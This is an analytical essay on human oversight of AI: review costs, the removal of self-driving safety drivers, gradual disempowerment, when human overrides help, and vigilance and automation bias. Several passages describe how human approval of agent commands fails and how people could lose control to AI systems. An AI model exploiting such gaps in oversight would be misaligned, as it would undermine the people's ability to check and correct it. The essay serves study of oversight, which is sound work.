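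Total harm can grow even when each decision to drop a review makes sense. A system that errs on 1 percent of 10,000 claims makes 100 errors, while one that errs on 0.1 percent of a million claims makes 1,000.

Reviewing only the riskiest claims is cheaper than reviewing them all. If 5 percent of claims contain half of all errors, their error rate is 1 percent even when the overall rate is 0.1 percent, and each of those reviews prevents $5 of harm. This works only if the company can tell which claims are risky. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on general assistant tasks have become little better at recognising their own failures, so a company could not safely let such an agent choose which of its decisions a person sees.

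### Checks that use up the savings

For some tasks, checking an AI's work properly may take nearly as much effort as doing the work by hand. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about British policing, where officials hope AI will free officers from paperwork. A government review estimated that fully digitising British public services would save more than £45 billion a year, partly through AI automation.

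Relins and Birks contrast two jobs that police might give to an AI system. A narrow program can estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Its developers know roughly how often it is wrong, and an officer can add facts that the program lacks, such as a recent change in the person's life, without repeating the calculation. A general-purpose model can summarise a case file, which is the analysis the officer would otherwise have done. To notice that the summary omits an important witness, the officer has to know the file already or read it.

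The promised automation is therefore "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". For example, an officer may need an hour to read a file and write a summary. If a model writes the summary and the officer spends ten minutes checking its statements against the file, the police save 50 minutes but may miss something the model left out. If the officer reads the whole file instead, which takes 45 minutes, the police save only 15.

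The argument is strongest for this kind of work and weaker where checking the work is much easier than doing it. For example, a computer can check a proof that took a month to write without anyone having to redo the mathematics. Relins and Birks point out that code that passes its tests is often still unfit for use, but the tests catch some faults with little effort. Police could also have a person thoroughly check a random sample of summaries. This would show how often the model omits something important, though it would not protect people whose files fell outside the sample.

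A police force may not know in advance which documents will matter, so it cannot solve the problem by reserving careful checks for important decisions. A routine incident summary can later be what a supervisor reads when deciding whether a child is in danger. Relins and Birks want police to prefer narrow tools where these would work, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks.

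Security specialists have drawn a different conclusion about companies' AI agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands and warns that human approval is not always the right safeguard. If a thousand agents each asked for approval five times an hour, and each request took a person 30 seconds, the company would need about 42 people doing nothing else, and they would soon tire of reading the requests.

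Companies could instead rely on the restricted access and automatic cut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, with people on the loop or over it. A rule that prevents an agent from deleting any customer records protects those records better than a tired approver does. But such a rule also blocks necessary deletions, and somebody still has to set the rules.

### How driving lost its driver

Developers of self-driving cars first made a person responsible for checking the system and later removed that person. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives without supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city.

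In about 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras filmed them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, said in 2017 that Google gave up supervised driving within days of the sleeping incident and turned to cars that would never need a person to take over. The employees had stopped watching because the car drove well, so improving it further would have made the problem worse.

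A few months before its fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. This saved money but left nobody to notice when the remaining operator looked away. Federal investigators criticised the company for failing to guard against complacency among its operators.

Other carmakers, including General Motors and Ford, still sell automated driving systems that the driver must supervise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, warns that monitoring these systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much.

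Driverless taxis still rely on people for help. When a Waymo car cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car still does the driving. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. With one worker for every 40 or so cars, they cannot watch them all, so most of this work is what Gaube and colleagues call a handover, in which the car has to detect that it needs help.

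Remote workers can also make mistakes. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and prompted a worker to say whether the bus had its warning signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children could have been crossing, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board.

#### The safety record

The best independent comparison favours the driverless cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of 2024. Companies must report even small scrapes, but human drivers often don't report more serious crashes. The researchers therefore read the crash reports one by one and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

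That left 64 crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had about four per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where its cars had driven little. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower overall. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

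The comparison has gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless trips on freeways during the study and that its cars often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. The study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its permit to operate in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so Waymo's record does not show how safe other companies' driverless cars are.

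Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles in five cities through June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had about 185 crashes with injuries, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,025 it would expect from human drivers. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Deaths alone are still too rare for a precise comparison, since American drivers would kill only about three people over that distance.

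A good average can also hide a recurring dangerous error. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began examining 2,895 Waymo cars because some had passed stopped school buses, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes. Waymo had corrected its software a year earlier, but most of the reported incidents came after that. According to the company's recall filing, nobody had been hit. A fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet, so it can endanger people across a much wider area than one human driver who ignores school buses.

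All these figures compare a driverless car with a human driver, not with the same car plus an attentive supervisor, who might have stopped for the buses. The case for removing the supervisor depends on Google's finding that people do not stay attentive for long.

#### Whether other work can follow

Several things made it possible to take the driver out. The task was narrow, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A car in difficulty can usually stop, and stopping is seldom the worst outcome. Crashes are visible and easy to count, and good records show how often human drivers crash. Waymo tested its cars with safety drivers for years, and it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether the cars are ready. If a car injures someone, the company may have to pay, and regulators can order a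 recall.

An agent that moves billing software to a new database has few of these advantages. Each company's records are different, so success at one gives limited evidence about the next. Stopping halfway can leave the accounts in a worse state than before. A wrong balance may go unnoticed for months. Nobody publishes how often human programmers make the same mistake.

Some other jobs look more like driving. A warehouse robot can stop safely, and its owner can count damaged goods. A program that sorts incoming post has a narrow task, and recipients notice its errors. In such work, companies could compare unsupervised systems with people and remove the human check when the results justified it. For general-purpose agents in high-stakes work, the evidence from driving supports Narayanan's rule, because Waymo gave up generality to remove the person.

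### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Replacing people with AI systems could be sensible in each case and still leave humanity worse off. Kulveit and colleagues call this danger gradual disempowerment. It can arise from many ordinary decisions to use an AI system because it is cheaper or better than a person, without a coup or a sudden rebellion by machines.

They first claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems have always needed people to function.

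| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. | AI does the work, wages shrink and people have less to spend. |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. | AI systems create and spread ideas, so a harmful idea can survive without healthy followers. |
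| State | Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. | Governments tax AI profits and use AI for administration and security. |

As this need for people shrinks, their influence shrinks too. Existing incentives that harm people may also become more dangerous, because AI systems could act on them more effectively. For instance, a media company that profits from addictive videos could use AI to make them harder to resist.

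The three systems then weaken one another. People who have lost their wages might ask the government to support them from taxes on AI companies. The government would then control their income and no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Meanwhile, AI companies could use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

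In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably but have little say over the direction of the economy or the state. In the extreme outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential risk and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

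#### Whether someone would stay in charge

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, thinks this process would more likely concentrate power in a few people than take it from everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax the profits. People would still decide which films to watch and which products to buy.

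Davidson finds it especially hard to see how heads of government and of AI companies could lose control if their systems were aligned, that is, did what people intended. Those leaders could ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

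Capital may protect people less well than Davidson suggests. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights. Most people also own too little capital to live on, as Davidson accepts, so the reply offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group that would keep its wealth and power.

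Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might get them more of what they want than they could achieve themselves. This objection is strong for someone who values human control only because it leads to good decisions, but weaker for someone who thinks legitimacy requires that people can take power back, since a gradual handover might leave them unable to.

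Whether society would notice in time is also disputed. Davidson expects a slow process to give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticising such scenarios for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as when customers who believe a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing influence could therefore lead to political movements and serious conflict long before AI systems ran the economy.

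*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might come to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own or act against their own values. It found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It did not count deferring to the AI as a problem in itself, since taking good advice can help people get what they want. These results are reassuring about most individual users' conversations, but they cannot show whether companies and governments will continue to need people.

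Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but some kinds of resistance work only while their labour is needed. Bus drivers can win concessions by striking because the city cannot run its buses without them. If the buses drove themselves, the former drivers could still vote, protest and go to court, but they could no longer stop the buses by striking. People who want rules that keep humans in charge therefore have a reason to seek those rules while employers and governments still need their labour.

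## Whether a person improves on a stronger system

Reviewers prevent some errors, but they also introduce others because they sometimes overrule a decision that was right. An insurer deciding whether a review is worth its cost needs to count both. Even a free review can make results worse, and this becomes more likely as the AI system improves.

### The override condition

Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *r* of its wrong outputs and spoils a share *f* of its right ones. After the review, the share of right outputs is

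*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The first term counts the right outputs that she left alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that she put right. Her work raises accuracy if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*r*, outnumber the spoiled outputs, *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*r*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When the system is 90 percent accurate, the right-hand side is 9, so to improve on it she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 99 percent accuracy, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The threshold rises because a more accurate system leaves her fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to spoil.

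The table shows the results when one reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from systems of different quality. She always corrects half of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the right outputs, so her own ratio is 25.

| System's accuracy alone | Ratio needed | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 2.3 | 150 | 14 | 83.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 | 50 | 18 | 93.2 percent |
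| 96 percent | 24 | 20 | 19 | 96.1 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 | 5 | 20 | 97.5 percent |

She helps until the system's accuracy passes *r*/(*r* + *f*), which for her is about 96 percent. In practice she would probably stop helping sooner, because the errors that remain in a better system tend to be hard to see.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI system diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80 percent correctly, and raises the question of how the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. If they always went with their own diagnosis, the hospital's accuracy would fall to 80 percent. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can improve on it only if she knows which of her disagreements with it to act on.

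Information the system lacks can give her that knowledge. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets ten wrong, four of them because it has no access to notes about earlier operations. A radiologist who overrides it only when the notes explain what is on the scan might correct those four and change one right answer to a wrong one. She would then be overriding wrong answers at about 400 times the rate she overrides right ones, well above the 99 times she needs, even if she reads scans much less accurately than the system does. She keeps this advantage until the hospital gives the system access to the notes.

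The condition also changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. In the billing job, a programmer who blocks a legitimate deletion causes a short delay, but if she allows a bad one, a customer's records may be lost. If the second mistake does 20 times as much harm as the first, the ratio she needs at 99 percent accuracy falls from 99 to about 5. People can therefore be useful for blocking a system's harmful actions even when they could not improve its answers.

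### What experiments on human-AI teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the meta-analysis expresses each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

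On average, the teams did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better partner alone. The second average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team did 0.46 better than the person alone, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, as in the override condition.

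One of the studies used the same design for several tasks, and its AI happened to be 73 percent accurate in two of them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Both tasks required the same ratio, 2.7, so the difference in results came from the people. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred bird pictures. In the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

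The meta-analysis compares each team with its own AI, so it doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the first table above, accuracy after review keeps rising as the system improves, even after the reviewer starts to introduce more errors than they correct. A hospital that buys a better system should still expect better diagnoses, but it may get the best ones without a doctor's review.

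The comparison with the better partner is also a little unfair to the teams, because whichever partner scored higher in an experiment may have had some luck, which sets the target slightly too high. The meta-analysis left out work that neither partner could do alone, and most of its tasks involved choosing from a fixed list. When people and AI created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the teams beat the better partner by 0.19, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Writing software is closer to this open-ended work. All of these experiments predate agents that can work alone for a day.

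### The rise and end of human-computer teams in chess

Such teams have a longer history in chess. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer, and drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

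In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. According to Kasparov, the amateurs were better at directing their machines to examine the positions that mattered. A strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer playing alone.

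People could add something to the programs of that period because a good player could recognise the programs' weaknesses, such as missing plans that took many moves to work. Programmers later removed most of these weaknesses. The best programs are now rated at least 600 points above the world champion. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, which is about 3 percent for a gap of 600 points.

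In correspondence chess, players may use computers and take days over each move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Play is so close to perfect that a person can correct hardly anything. People did improve on the programs in 1998 and 2005, but their advantage depended on particular weaknesses in the programs and disappeared once those weaknesses were gone.

### Diagnosis with and without a doctor

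In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Experts who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 graded their reasoning. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4, 74 percent for doctors without it, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. In medical practice, though, the doctor often knows things that the machine does not.

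The doctors had access to a much better diagnostician and gained almost nothing from it. They may have asked it poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, points out that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Even when GPT-4 worked alone, it relied on people who had questioned and examined the patients and decided which facts belonged in the descriptions.

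A better procedure for working with AI helps clinicians. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85 percent if the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent if it went second, compared with 75 percent for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either group working with it. With this procedure, doctors gained most of the benefit that those in the earlier trial had missed, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI's own performance.

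Results were similar when doctors decided how to treat patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without. They also took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

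Extra information does not help a doctor improve on an AI tool if the doctor cannot tell when that information matters. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika discuss an MIT experiment with CheXpert, a tool that reads chest X-rays better than two thirds of radiologists. The radiologists had medical histories that the tool lacked, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. According to Autor and Manyika, the radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure and their own judgment was better. Autor and Manyika blame a design that left doctors to choose between the tool's verdict and their own, with no way to discuss them.

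Designers have often tried to solve this by adding explanations or confidence scores to the AI's advice. Neither made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A later study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format of the advice mattered a good deal, but that two common formats, a plain answer and a list of possible diagnoses, brought no significant gain.

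Another option is to combine human and AI diagnoses without giving either side the final decision. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a formula to combine doctors' answers to 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The combinations beat doctors alone and models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Doctors didn't have to know when to overrule a model, but this method does require each doctor to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which takes as much of their time as working without it.

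#### The Swedish mammography trial

The best-known success of a human-AI combination is in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) also reports 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent,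 according to ecancer's report on the trial.

The trial is much stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because it involved real patients and counted cancers that turned up later. It shows that doctors do better with AI than without it. It cannot show whether adding doctors improves on AI alone, because the system never decided by itself which women to call back.

The division of work probably helped. The system showed the radiologists where to concentrate, and they judged the scans themselves instead of approving or rejecting a finished diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing tasks this way, but found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either partner alone, though again this could be chance.

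### How much direction AI needed in mathematics and biology

A person who cannot improve an AI system's answers may still be needed to choose which questions it works on. In autumn 2026, however, AI systems produced important mathematics with very little human direction.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

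Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve its hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI released a refutation with a computer-checked proof and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

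An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, appeared in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions it only briefly, as a proof that came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

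These results leave little doubt that AI can solve important problems without a person steering it at each step. They are weaker evidence that it can choose what to work on. Mathematicians had already posed the famous problems and agreed that they mattered, and the rules of logic determine when a proof is finished. This made it unusually easy to decide what to work on and when it was done. OpenAI could also try 4,000 problems and keep the roughly one in eleven on which the model made progress, whereas a hospital could not try 4,000 treatments on patients in the same way.

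People's contribution is harder to measure when nobody had posed the exact question in advance. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested.

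Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This addresses the worry about copying but not the one about guidance. If a biologist's short instruction narrowed the search from a million candidate gene clusters to a thousand, the biologist would have ruled out 99.9 percent of them before any agent started. Anthropic could help settle how much the guidance mattered by publishing every instruction the agents received, then repeating the search with a much vaguer one. Even if the agents found the system again, somebody would still have to find out what it does, which nobody knew as of early October.

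### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Researchers have also tried to measure this kind of judgment, often called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments for a problem they are given. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them on one chip. The model then read the results and chose again, for up to 40 hours of computing time. The coding agent was the same in every test, so skill at programming could not be mistaken for skill at choosing experiments.

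Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and computing limits, at least two on each task. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing time the model needed to reach a given score with the time needed in the best expert attempt at the same task. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 would have a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

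The interval is wide because there were few tasks and their results varied greatly. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an older model, Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, even a fall of that size could be chance, and the experts never did the tasks with the scoring method hidden.

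People were still better at checking whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An expert working with the model might therefore have improved on it, but *TasteVal* only compared models with unaided experts. It also found no submission, by a model or an expert, with a component that was new to the literature, so its findings on novelty are not evidence of a human advantage.

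In *TasteVal*, people chose the problem and the measure of success. People also chose both in August 2026, when Anthropic had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) argues that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that automating the measurable work would give them more time to do so.

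Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a Claude model had written. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which researchers felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, and most models did little better than chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

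These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter thought the models, too, had too little chance to think. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time.

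More importantly, *TasteVal* scores a model by how its experiments turn out, while *TASTE* scores it by whether it agrees with experts. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points on *TASTE* whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The gap between 60 and 77 percent shows that models judge proposals differently from researchers. To find out who judges better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many of the pairs and compare the results.

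Evidence from other fields also suggests that models are better at designing studies than at choosing questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test has the same weakness as *TASTE*, since a brilliant idea that no human had in 2026 would count as a miss.

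Everyday work gives a simpler reason why people still have to direct these systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. A person who knows what she wants has information the system lacks, so she can meet the override condition even when the system is far more intelligent than she is.

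### A test of whether human direction still adds anything

Most of these studies compare people against AI, or people who use AI against people who don't. As with forecasting, the comparison that matters is between experts directing an AI and the same AI working alone.

Researchers could give one system the same broad aim and budget in many projects. In half of them, chosen at random, experts would pick the questions, redirect the agents and decide when the work was finished. In the other half, the system would make these decisions. Judges who did not know which projects experts had directed would later score the outcomes, such as whether a drug worked or whether other mathematicians used a theorem. If the directed projects did no better, the experts' direction would not have improved the outcomes.

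A small trial could easily miss a modest benefit, so a finding of no difference would not be conclusive. If about half of the projects succeeded, researchers would need roughly 770 in each group to measure the difference to within five percentage points. A trial of that size could be run in mathematics now. If mathematicians had directed OpenAI's model on a random half of its 4,000 problems, the comparison would have been accurate to within about two points. Drug development may not be able to run such a test for decades, because its projects are few, long and expensive.

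If the directed projects did worse, the experts might still have something to offer but have intervened too often, like the people who judged the hotel reviews. The trial would therefore have to give them time to learn when to leave the system alone. If experienced directors still added nothing in several trials, people would no longer be needed to choose the work in that field.

Such a trial could not test the broad aim, because both groups would receive the same one. It could show a health ministry that AI finds better cancer treatments without human direction, but not whether to spend the money on cancer or on care for the elderly, because, as Farrell and Shalizi argue, such goals have no common measure.

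## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how many they can check

The share of an AI system's errors that a reviewer catches depends on how long they have been checking, how rare the errors are, how the system presents its work and whether the reviewer still practises that work themselves. Calculations that assume a fixed share, such as half, do so for convenience. Even a good reviewer can check only a limited amount of work in a day, while AI agents can act around the clock.

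### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants whose operators had once controlled the machinery by hand. Engineers automated these plants partly because they considered the operators unreliable, but still expected them to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Taking over from an automatic system and checking its decisions both get harder as the system improves. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gets little practice, yet she has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when she most needs her skill. If the engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than she does, she may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their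 operators.

A plant can still become safer while its oversight gets worse. Suppose an automatic system fails 100 times a year and its operators catch 90 of the failures, which leaves ten accidents. A better system fails ten times a year, but the operators, now out of practice, catch only half of the failures, which leaves five accidents. A company that assumed its operators still caught 90% of failures would expect only one.

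### Attention during a long session

Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over time, tends to fall during a long watch. People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

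Programmers who supervise coding agents have a similar task, because nearly every command they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

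Testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own company's software, who might be more careful. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But even if those programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost 60 percent.

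### Accepting wrong advice

An attentive reviewer may still accept a wrong answer because of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

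People can also rely too much on an AI system when it flags nothing. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. Both experiments included far more AI errors than normally occur in a clinic, so they show that these errors can mislead readers, but not how often this happens in practice.

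Training may not be enough to keep reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model available to consult. Doctors whose model gave advice with errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave advice without planted errors. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it could not show whether the course had helped somewhat.

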